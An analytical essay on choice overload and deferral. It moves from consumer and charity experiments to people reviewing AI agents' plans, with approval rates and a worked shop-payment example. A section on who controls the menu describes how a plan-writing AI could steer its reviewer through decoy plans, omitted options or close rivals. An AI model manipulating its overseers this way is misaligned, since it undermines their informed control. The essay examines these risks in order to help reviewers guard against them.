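Iyengar and Lepper ran a laboratory study that looks more like the pen experiment. People chose and tasted a chocolate from a display of 6 or 30, and could then take a box of chocolates instead of money for taking part. Of those who had seen 6 chocolates, 48% took the box, compared with 12% of those who had seen 30.

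Later attempts to repeat these results failed. *Can There Ever Be Too Many Options?* (Scheibehenne, Greifeneder and Todd, 2010) compares the studies using Cohen's *d*, the difference in results between the two menus divided by the standard deviation. A positive *d* means that the larger menu did worse. The original jam study, with 249 people, has a *d* of 0.77. Scheibehenne's repeat in an upscale German supermarket, with 504 people, has a *d* of 0.02. Those results are more than four standard errors apart, so chance is a poor explanation for the gap. The dissertation that reports the repeat, *The Effect of Having Too Much Choice*, found no effect in three replications with 850 people. Six more experiments ruled out most of the conditions that might explain when the effect occurs.

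### Retirement plans with more funds

Sethi-Iyengar and colleagues examined whether large menus also put people off decisions more important than buying jam. They used 2001 records from the investment company Vanguard on 793,794 employees in 647 workplace retirement plans. These were 401(k) plans, into which American employees can pay part of their salary before tax. The plans offered between 2 and 59 funds, and about 71% of the employees paid something in.

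Other things being equal, participation was 1.5 to 2 percentage points lower for every ten extra funds. The fitted curve falls from 75% with two funds to roughly 60% with 59. In one regression, participation was 0.2 points lower per extra fund, with a standard error of 0.083, so the 95% confidence interval for ten funds is about 0.4 to 3.6 points. In the same regression, ten extra funds are associated with about the same drop in participation as an employer match that is 11 percentage points lower.

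Employers chose the funds, though, and an employer worried about low enrolment might add more to attract people. That would produce the same correlation even if long menus deterred nobody. Sethi-Iyengar and colleagues controlled for pay, age, sex, tenure, neighbourhood wealth, employer matching, plan size and other factors. They didn't list controls for whether the employer enrolled people automatically or also provided a traditional pension, and either could affect participation.

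They also had no direct count of the funds on offer, so they counted the funds that at least one participant used. They point out that the resulting error probably works against their conclusion. A plan that few people join will tend to have fewer funds in use, which makes short menus look worse than they are.

The records can't show why people stayed out. The sample leaves out anyone hired during 2001, so each non-participant had at least a year to join. Some may have been putting it off all that time, while others may have decided against saving.

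Employees who did join seem to have coped with long menus by ignoring most of the funds. Huberman and Jiang (2006), in *Offering versus Choice in 401(k) Plans*, found that participants typically used three or four funds, however many the plan offered. An extra fund on a long menu shouldn't matter much to people who can narrow it this way, but those who stay out may be the ones who can't.

A fall of 0.2 points per fund is also much smaller than the 12-point rise in waiting when the better Aiwa was offered alongside the Sony. Every plan in the data had more than one fund, and most had between 10 and 30, so the curve provides little evidence about the effect of adding the first few funds.

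### An average close to zero

Scheibehenne and colleagues pooled 63 comparisons from 50 experiments with 5,036 participants. They left out correlational work such as the retirement data. The average *d* was 0.02, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.09 to 0.12. The 12-point rise in waiting in the CD player study corresponds to a *d* of about 0.25, while a *d* of 0.02 would correspond to a rise of about one point.

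The results varied a lot around that average. The estimated standard deviation of the true effects is about 0.35, so quite a few experiments could have had sizeable effects in either direction. But most of the variation beyond chance came from a few extreme results. Removing the six highest and six lowest cut the share of variation that chance can't explain from 68% to 22% and left the average at about zero.

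Chernev, Böckenholt and Goodman objected in 2010 that such an average means little if large menus help some people and hurt others. Several of the pooled experiments show this kind of split. The last column of the table below gives the gap between the two effects divided by its approximate standard error, calculated from the published variances.

| Options | Effect when choosing should be easier | Effect when choosing should be harder | Gap in standard errors |
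|---|---|---|---|
| Chocolates | −0.36 (clear preferences) | 0.72 (no clear preferences) | 2.5 |
| Pencils | −0.12 (one attribute) | 0.81 (six attributes) | 2.0 |
| MP3 players | −0.28 (four attributes) | 0.54 (nine attributes) | 2.1 |
| Chocolates | 0.08 (no time pressure) | 1.21 (time pressure) | 1.7 |
| Coffee | 0.09 (familiar) | 0.64 (unfamiliar) | 1.3 |

The two effects in the first row average 0.18, which describes neither group of chocolate eaters.

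In *Reply to Chernev, Böckenholt, & Goodman* (2011), Scheibehenne, Greifeneder and Todd say that they had originally left out the conditions with prior preferences or time pressure, and added them because the journal's reviewers, one of whom was among the three critics, asked them to. Without those conditions, the average effect is 0.04. Also excluding their own studies raises it to 0.14, but the confidence interval still includes zero. They also note that participants in 58 of the 63 comparisons had no strong prior preferences. If lacking a preference were enough to cause overload, the average should have been well above zero.

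### Why a second meta-analysis found an effect

Chernev, Böckenholt and Goodman (2015), in *When Product Assortment Leads to Choice Overload*, pooled 99 observations from 7,202 people. They found that larger menus do more harm when the task is difficult, the set of options is complex, people are unsure what they prefer, or people mainly want to save effort. After accounting for these four factors, they found a significant overall effect of menu size.

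The two meta-analyses conflict less than they appear to. Scheibehenne and colleagues averaged the effect across the experiments researchers had happened to run. An overall estimate that accounts for moderators, the factors that change the effect's size or direction, depends on which levels of those factors are treated as typical. In the first row of the table, for example, the effect is −0.36 if the typical customer knows what they like, 0.18 if they are equally likely to know or not, and 0.72 if they have no idea.

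More seriously, the moderators may partly reflect what journals publish. Suppose that menu size makes no difference to anyone. A researcher who finds no overall effect can still compare experts with novices, or rushed people with unrushed ones. With ten independent comparisons, the chance that at least one is significant is about 40%. If journals publish only the significant comparisons, a later meta-analysis will seem to confirm moderators that don't exist.

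This literature shows some signs of selective publication. Scheibehenne and colleagues found that published experiments had effects 0.27 higher than unpublished ones, and *Reconciling the Paradoxical Findings of Choice Overload Through an Analytical Lens* (Zhang and Xu, 2021) mentions a p-curve analysis that also found little support for overload. Several of the gaps in the table are around two standard errors. Selective publication tends to produce gaps of that size, but small studies of a real effect would often produce them too. The evidence is strongest for prior preferences, because all three of Chernev's 2003 studies split in the same direction.

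The table also doesn't measure deferral, because none of its five rows counts people who chose nothing. The first row measures whether people would exchange the chocolate they had picked, and the other four measure satisfaction. Chernev and colleagues report that satisfaction, regret, deferral and switching are equally powerful measures of overload and that researchers can use them interchangeably. But these measures can differ for the same person, who may buy a jam and regret it, or buy nothing and be content.

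Two of the experiments that Scheibehenne and colleagues review come closer to deferral. In one, a large menu made people less likely to buy when they selected an option before deciding whether to buy, but not when they decided whether to buy first. In the other, people avoided choosing from a large set when they knew they would have to justify their choice. That fits Tversky and Shafir's idea that people wait when they lack a good reason to choose.

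### A peak that moves

Zhang and Xu have another explanation for the conflicting results. They think satisfaction rises with the number of options up to a peak and then falls, and that the peak comes at different points for different people and tasks.

Suppose that satisfaction drops with the square of the distance from the peak, and that an experimenter compares 6 options with 24. The larger menu does much worse if the peak is at 10, much better if it is at 20, and just as well if it is at 15, in which case the experimenter concludes that menu size doesn't matter. Making the curve steeper would enlarge the differences without reversing any of them. Zhang and Xu argue that the mixed results in the literature are likely only if the peak moves, and therefore that overload is real.

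This account treats going from one option to two differently from going from six to 24. Zhang and Xu treat it as settled that people prefer having two options to having one, so in their view adding a second option is always an improvement. Tversky and Shafir's CD player study found that a second option made people more likely to wait, though people can like having a choice and still put off making it.

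The pooled experiments can't settle that disagreement because none of the 63 comparisons in the 2010 meta-analysis starts from a single option, and only one starts from two. That comparison gave 60 people a choice of either 2 or 30 charities. The larger set did slightly better, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

### Counting the people who choose nothing

More recent studies of charitable giving measure whether people give at all. *Let Me Think About It* (Yeganloo, Moran and Jafri, 2025) reviews this work and describes one study in which the fewest people donated when the number of charities was intermediate, and another that tested 16 menu sizes and found no effect. The dip in the first study is the reverse of the curve that Zhang and Xu propose.

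Yeganloo and colleagues also ran a preregistered experiment in which 2,248 people could give real money to British charities. Offering more charities raised the average donation by about 4p, and letting people divide their money among several raised it by 23p, out of a possible £2.50. The number of people avoiding the decision rose only when there were many charities and participants could give to just one. This resembles Dhar's finding that students deferred less when they could buy both products. However, people who kept the money may simply have been refusing to give rather than putting off a decision.

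Larger sets of charities also made people both more satisfied and more regretful, so in this experiment at least, satisfaction and regret were not interchangeable measures.

The best evidence on very small menus comes from the Chinese retailer Alibaba. UCLA Anderson Review's *As Few as Three Options Can Be Too Many for Online Shoppers* summarizes a field experiment that Xiaoyang Long and colleagues published in 2024. When shoppers asked a seller about a product but bought nothing in the next five minutes, the site sent them a message showing that product alone or with one, two or three similar ones that an algorithm picked. More than 1.6 million people saw a message.

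Lists of two products brought the most clicks and purchases, and lists of three or four brought fewer. The drop after two was larger for expensive items and on working days. Long and colleagues suggest that people expect to regret a wrong choice, and that they expect more regret when the list is longer.

Here the second option and the third had opposite effects, which a single cause that grows with every addition can't easily explain. The timing of the losses is also evidence against ordinary decision conflict. About two thirds of the fall in purchases came from people who never clicked, so most of the lost buyers had not studied the products closely enough to find them hard to rank. They may have thought the longer message was an advertisement. The message also didn't limit what they could buy, because the rest of the site was still open to them, much as the jam coupon covered the whole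 brand.

These shoppers had already looked at the first product and hesitated, so the gain from adding a second fits the pattern seen with the apartments and the DVD players. The experiment did not include a group who were about to buy the first product, so it could not test whether a second would have made them wait.

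## When a reviewer of AI plans asks for more options or leaves things as they are

Alibaba's shoppers could ignore the messages. People who work with AI agents have more at stake, because an agent carries out its proposed plan if they agree.

Suppose a web shop loses a few orders a day to a fault in its payment code. The owner asks an AI agent to fix it, and the agent proposes two plans. One is a quick patch to the code. The other moves the shop to a different payment system, which takes longer but should prevent similar faults. The owner, as the reviewer, can approve a plan, ask for another, or leave the fault unfixed. The last two are both forms of choice deferral.

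### Systems that propose and people who approve

Eric Drexler, of the Centre for the Governance of AI, thinks people should organize advanced AI in roughly this way for any large task. In his open agency model, some systems propose varied plans on request, others compare and criticize the plans, and others carry out limited tasks with a budget and a schedule, while people direct the process. Drexler's everyday example is travel planning, where AI systems suggest trips, advise on them and make the bookings. Much writing on AI safety instead pictures a single agent that has its own goals, makes plans nobody else can see and acts on them.

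Most proposals in this model are never carried out, so turning one down is routine. The model separates roles, though Drexler accepts that one very capable AI system could fill all of them. davidad outlined a related design in *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*, but now considers it largely superseded by a later research programme, Safeguarded AI.

Coding agents already use a simpler version of this, usually with one plan at a time. In plan mode, Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code gives the user a written plan before it edits anything. According to the documentation page *permission modes*, the user can approve the plan and let the agent work, approve it but check each edit, or answer "No, keep planning" and explain what to change. The agent in *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) accepts only two answers, revise or approve.

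None of these answers means "leave things as they are". A user who wants that has to leave the approval screen or walk away. In the coding agent that xAI's *Plan Mode* describes, leaving the screen takes one keypress. The effect of walking away depends on the product. Claude Code normally blocks edits until the user approves the plan. Google's *Reviewing plans & giving feedback* explains that Jules, the company's coding agent, has a timer that eventually approves the plan if the user has navigated elsewhere.

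*Don't skip plan mode if I don't respond fast enough*, a forum thread about the coding tool Cursor, describes a third arrangement. A request to switch into plan mode expires after 15 seconds, and Cursor may then report it to the agent as rejected. A user who is away making tea can therefore miss the planning stage.

With Jules, doing nothing for long enough is a way of approving, much as doing nothing gave Pennsylvania drivers the full right to sue.

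### What each answer costs

Approving a plan is less of a commitment if the reviewer can undo it. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) looked at about a million actions by agents running on the company's models and estimated that 0.8% were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. That figure is for single actions, but a plan can involve hundreds. If irreversible actions were spread at random, a plan with 100 actions would have a 55% chance of including at least one. They probably cluster in certain kinds of work, so the true chance should be lower.

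Reviewers can sometimes approve part of a plan. In *Plans Work in Mysterious Ways*, Kumar, Dutta and colleagues (2026) tested a Microsoft spreadsheet tool that can run the first few steps and then stop so the user can look at the result. Six of the 24 participants used this feature. When the work is easy to undo, a reviewer may learn more from running a few steps than from reading another plan.

Producing another plan takes little computing, especially compared with letting the agent do the wrong thing. One developer quoted in *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent* (2026) always reviews the plan first, because a misunderstanding could otherwise waste a lot of the agent's work and tokens (the units of text AI companies charge for).

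The larger drawback of extra options is the attention they take. In *Calibrating Trustworthiness* (2026), participants chose between answers from language models, and their median time per choice ranged from 21 to 137 seconds. *Rethinking Opinion Measurement Interfaces for Human-in-the-Loop Optimization* (2026) found that people took longer over each decision when they had more options to judge, though not longer per option. A plan for replacing a payment system would take longer to read than most chatbot answers.

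A reviewer who asks for four plans may also read only some of them. *The Impact of Revealing Large Language Model Stochasticity* (2025) found no significant increase in workload when people received many responses instead of one, and suggests that they may not have engaged thoroughly with all of them.

Leaving things as they are takes no effort but can still do harm. A week's wait would be harmless if the owner had asked the agent to tidy up code that works, but the payment fault loses orders every day. If it also exposes customers' card details, each day of waiting may do more harm than the last, as more people find out about the weakness.

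### When two plans are nearly equal

Suppose the two plans are truly worth 10 and 9.8 to the owner. Tossing a coin gives 9.9 on average, which is 0.1 less than picking the better plan. If the owner puts off the decision until tomorrow, they lose 0.5, made up of 0.1 for the effort of thinking about it again and 0.4 for the orders lost over 20 hours at 0.02 an hour. Even if they then certainly pick the better plan, they end up with 9.5, which is 0.4 worse than tossing the coin.

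That would settle the matter if reviewers knew what plans were worth, but they have only estimates. Two plans with the same estimate can have very different true values.

Say that both estimates are 10, and that each plan's true value varies around 10 in a bell curve with standard deviation *s*. If the errors are independent, a reviewer who finds out both true values before choosing gains, on average,

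*s* / √π ≈ 0.56 *s*

A reviewer could instead find out the true value of one plan, take it if it is worth more than 10, and otherwise take the other plan. The average gain is *s* / √(2π), or about 0.40 *s*.

| Standard deviation of the error | Gain from checking one plan | Gain from checking both |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.08 | 0.11 |
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.56 |
| 3 | 1.20 | 1.69 |

If the delay from checking loses 0.5 in value, checking is a waste when the error is 0.2, roughly breaks even when the error is 1, and is clearly worthwhile when the error is 3. Two reviewers might both be unable to tell which plan is better, yet one could be right to wait while the other should toss a coin. Most of the gain comes from the first plan checked, so a reviewer who is short of time can study one plan properly and leave the other.

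If both plans come from the same model, their errors are unlikely to be independent. Both might be based on the false assumption that the shop keeps all its orders in one database. If the plans share their errors completely, comparing them is useless, because both are wrong in the same way and by the same amount. Comparing either plan with the status quo can still help. Suppose the status quo is worth 9 and the error is 3. A reviewer who finds out a plan's true value, and keeps the status quo if the plan is worse, gains about 0.76 on average.

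The benefit of requesting another plan shrinks quickly, even for a reviewer who can judge plans perfectly. If the value of plans varies with a standard deviation of 1, a second plan raises the expected value of the best one by 0.56. A third adds 0.28, a fourth 0.18 and a fifth 0.13. A reviewer who has to decide in advance how many plans to request, and who thinks reading each one is worth the effort only if it adds at least 0.2, should request three.

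### Experiments with several AI suggestions

In a number of recent experiments, people received several AI suggestions. Most of these experiments can't show whether a second plan makes reviewers defer, because participants had to give an answer.

Tsuchiya and Baba (2026), in *More Isn't Always Better*, had 348 people make predictions about strangers, such as whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. Participants made a first guess, read advice from one, three or five AI advisers, each right 70% of the time, and then answered again. People were more accurate with three advisers than with one, but no more accurate with five than with three. If the advisers had made independent mistakes, a majority of three would have been right 78% of the time and a majority of five 84%. But the advisers were simple models trained on the same data, so they probably made many of the same mistakes.

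Participants relied too heavily on advisers who all agreed, and wide disagreement confused them. Confused people might well have put off the decision, but the experiment made them choose one of two predictions. Extra advisers also differ from extra options, because someone with five advisers still had only two possible answers.

*Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* (Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) did vary the options. Its 1,600 participants played a game where they tried to contain a wildfire by choosing which burning tile on a map to deal with next. An AI agent rated the possible moves, and the system blocked those that scored well below the best. Players with this help did about 30% better than players without it, and slightly better than the agent alone. They had to choose one of the remaining moves.

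*Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) cites a similar finding from image labelling, where people were more accurate when they had to choose from a set of likely labels. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026), participants read three AI advisers' replies to each of eight dilemmas and had to select the adviser they would want to ask. These designs suit questions about accuracy or preference, but participants couldn't answer "none of them".

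People who are free to use several AI outputs as they like often combine them. Users interviewed for *LLMartini* (2025) rated the need to use several models at once at 5.53 out of 7 on average, and many merged the outputs into their own version. Some of the developers in *The Work Behind Delegation* (2026) had several agents help with a plan and used the agents' disagreements to find gaps in it. The shop owner could similarly patch the code today and change the payment system next month, and would then no longer have to choose between the two plans.

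The closest evidence on deferral is the 2025 trial in which physicians who were offered several drug suggestions kept the existing plan less often than those offered one. But a physician can assess a familiar drug in seconds, and a reviewer can rarely assess a plan with many steps that quickly.

### How often users send work back

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that, in real use, people reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents but only 3% of its requests for permission to take a single action, such as running a command. Many of the rejected plans probably went back for revision, since the option for rejecting a plan is labeled "No, keep planning". In the Microsoft study, 10 of the 24 participants (42%) changed the first plan, but with so few people the margin of error is about 20 points either way.

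These users were mostly looking at a single plan, so the figures are a baseline and don't show what adding a second plan would do. The 39% rejection rate is close to the highest single-product deferral rate in the consumer studies where adding a second product increased deferral. That leaves a fair number of doubters whom a second plan might win over. Unlike an answering machine, a plan can also be changed on the spot at the user's request.

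The 3% rejection rate for single actions doesn't necessarily mean the actions were fine. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers and, once in each session, replaced a permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests. The testers weren't working on their own projects, and Anthropic was arguing for replacing these requests with an automated check. Even so, the decline suggests that people who have to answer requests all day stop reading them. Such reviewers already approve too much, and a campaign against deferral would make them approve even more.

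For *SWE-chat* (2026), Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues collected almost 18,000 sessions from programmers who had agreed to share their logs. In the Claude Code sessions, users interrupted the agent or objected to its work on 50% of prompts. Nearly all of these responses were corrections, rejections or reports of failure made after the agent had finished a turn. Many of them aren't deferral, because a user who corrects finished work may well keep most of it. The programmers were also early adopters, and a language model classified the responses.

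People seem to step in at different times as they gain experience. Anthropic found that new users let Claude Code act without any approval in about 20% of sessions and interrupted it in about 5% of turns. The most experienced users let it act without approval in over 40% of sessions and interrupted it in about 9% of turns. Approving first and objecting later is reasonable for code that the user can test and restore, but much less reasonable for an email to a customer.

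When Claude Code stopped on its own initiative, the most common reason, at 35%, was to offer the user a choice between approaches. Baumann and colleagues found that it stopped to ask something in about 3% of turns, so it would offer such a choice in about 1% of turns. They also note that Anthropic had reported many more stops, so the true figure could be much higher.

Neither source reports what users did next. A company with these logs could test the classic claim directly by showing a random half of users both approaches and the other half only the first. It could then record how many in each group approved an approach, asked for something else or abandoned the task.

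### Waiting as a safeguard and as avoidance

The argument for waiting is strongest when the reviewer finds a plan hard to check or hard to undo. Drexler writes that poorly explained plans are good candidates for rejection. This fits the earlier calculation, because a reviewer who can't follow a plan can only roughly estimate its value, and checking is worthwhile when the estimate is rough. If the shop's new payment system would permanently delete the old order records, it is worth spending an hour asking about backups.

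Planning first also saves some work later. Kumar and colleagues had each participant do one task with a plan and a similar one without. With the plan, people took longer on average (10.4 minutes rather than 8.8) but spent fewer turns refining the spreadsheet (1.4 rather than 2.2), and the agent generated about 11,000 tokens rather than 17,000. The finished spreadsheets were much the same, so planning moved the work earlier without improving the result. Much of the planning consisted of answering the agent's questions, and people answered 88 of the 99. The study therefore gives more support to clarifying one plan than to collecting several.

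However, the shop is still losing orders. Waiting is easy to mistake for caution because the harm it does was already happening and nobody has to approve it. A reviewer may expect blame for approving a plan that fails, but not for still considering one when things get worse. Shafir's assumption that changing the status quo needs more justification than keeping it would apply strongly to such a reviewer. Some harms also happen too fast for a careful review. If an intruder is already in the system, for example, an owner who asks for a fourth way to shut them out has probably asked for too many options.

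An AI system can always produce another plan, so a reviewer can keep asking for one more version indefinitely. Each new version may be just different enough to seem worth reading. Shoppers, by contrast, eventually run out of shops, and the Ontario physicians who put off prescribing a drug knew that a surgeon would see the patient.

### Who controls the menu

A system that writes the plans also determines which plans the reviewer sees. If its developers trained it to get plans approved, it might learn to add filler options that make approval more likely, whether or not anyone intended this.

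The consumer studies suggest two ways a system could influence its owner's decision by adding options. Adding an obviously bad plan might make the owner more likely to approve a decent one, as the inferior Aiwa did for the Sony. Adding a close rival might lead the owner to put off approving any plan, which would benefit a system that did better under the status quo. Neither effect has proved reliable, though, and a close rival could instead make the owner more likely to approve something, as a second drug did with the physicians.

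Leaving a plan out is more dependable than adding a decoy, and it works even on a perfectly rational reviewer. Suppose the best plan is worth 10 to the reviewer, another is worth 7, and the status quo is worth 5. A reviewer who sees only the plan worth 7 will approve it without hesitating and lose the 3 that the best plan would have added. If a decoy instead moved 10 reviewers in 100 from the better plan to the worse one, the average loss would be 0.3.

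The wildfire game shows how much a menu can affect results when the system behind it is good. One setting controlled how far a move could score below the best one and still be available. At one extreme players could make any move, and at the other only the one the agent scored highest. The best results came from a setting in between. Players could not overrule the agent, so an agent with poor judgement would have kept them from making good moves.

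In the open agency model, another proposer can supply the plan the first one left out. This helps only as far as the proposers differ, and two copies of one model may well omit the same plan. Critics can help too. Google's *Introducing the Planning Critic for Auto-Approved Plans* (2026) reports that adding a second agent to criticize and improve plans before Jules starts work reduced task failures by 9.5%. If 20 tasks in 100 had failed before, about 18 would fail now. No person checks these plans, so the result is evidence about their quality and doesn't show how people choose between plans.

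A reviewer can guard against omitted options by asking for another plan, preferably from a different system. A rule that discouraged all deferral would therefore give more power to whichever system wrote the first list of options.

### Remedies and where the evidence comes from

Reviewers who want to defer could have to write down what they hope to learn. If a reviewer writes "whether the new system keeps customers' saved cards", someone can find out. If they can't name anything that would change their choice, waiting is unlikely to help. *Think Before You Accept* (2026) tested a related rule on students reviewing eight AI suggestions for their writing, half of them flawed. One group of 65 had to justify each decision to accept or reject a suggestion, and another 65 decided without giving reasons.

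That experiment did not test the effect of requiring a reason for waiting, because every student had to accept or reject each suggestion. Requiring a reason only for approval could increase deferral, as it seems to have done in one of the choice overload experiments. Requiring a reason for deferral might reduce it, but this is an inference from consumer studies.

The suggestion to limit rounds of new plans is also an inference. It is based on the small gains from a fourth and fifth plan in the calculation above, and on Tversky and Shafir's finding that students returned a questionnaire more often when they had a deadline. How well a limit works depends largely on what happens when the rounds run out. Jules approves the plan when its timer runs out, which is convenient for code that is easy to restore but dangerous for anything that isn't. Sending the decision to a second person would be slower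 and usually safer.

A reviewer could also decide whether any plan beats the present state before deciding which plan is best. This would focus effort on guarding against errors that the plans share. The evidence again comes from consumers. Dhar and Nowlis's results suggest that asking "whether" first can either lower deferral or raise it, which would be welcome if the plans were bad.

Of the ways to reduce deferral, putting a price on the trade-offs has the best experimental support, but that support comes only from students choosing products. The owner could estimate the value of a day's lost orders and of an hour's programming, then compare the plans in the same unit. Those prices might be badly wrong, though, and having them could make the owner feel too sure to check.

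*Pandora's Box Reopened* (2025) makes a theoretical case for recommending one option. In its model, people who want to limit their regret become less willing to examine options as the number grows, because they fear spending effort on the wrong ones. This reluctance is strongest when the options look alike, and a recommendation gives people somewhere to start. The result is mathematical and still needs to be tested on reviewers. A recommendation from the system that wrote the plans would also increase that system's influence, so a separate critic would be a better source.
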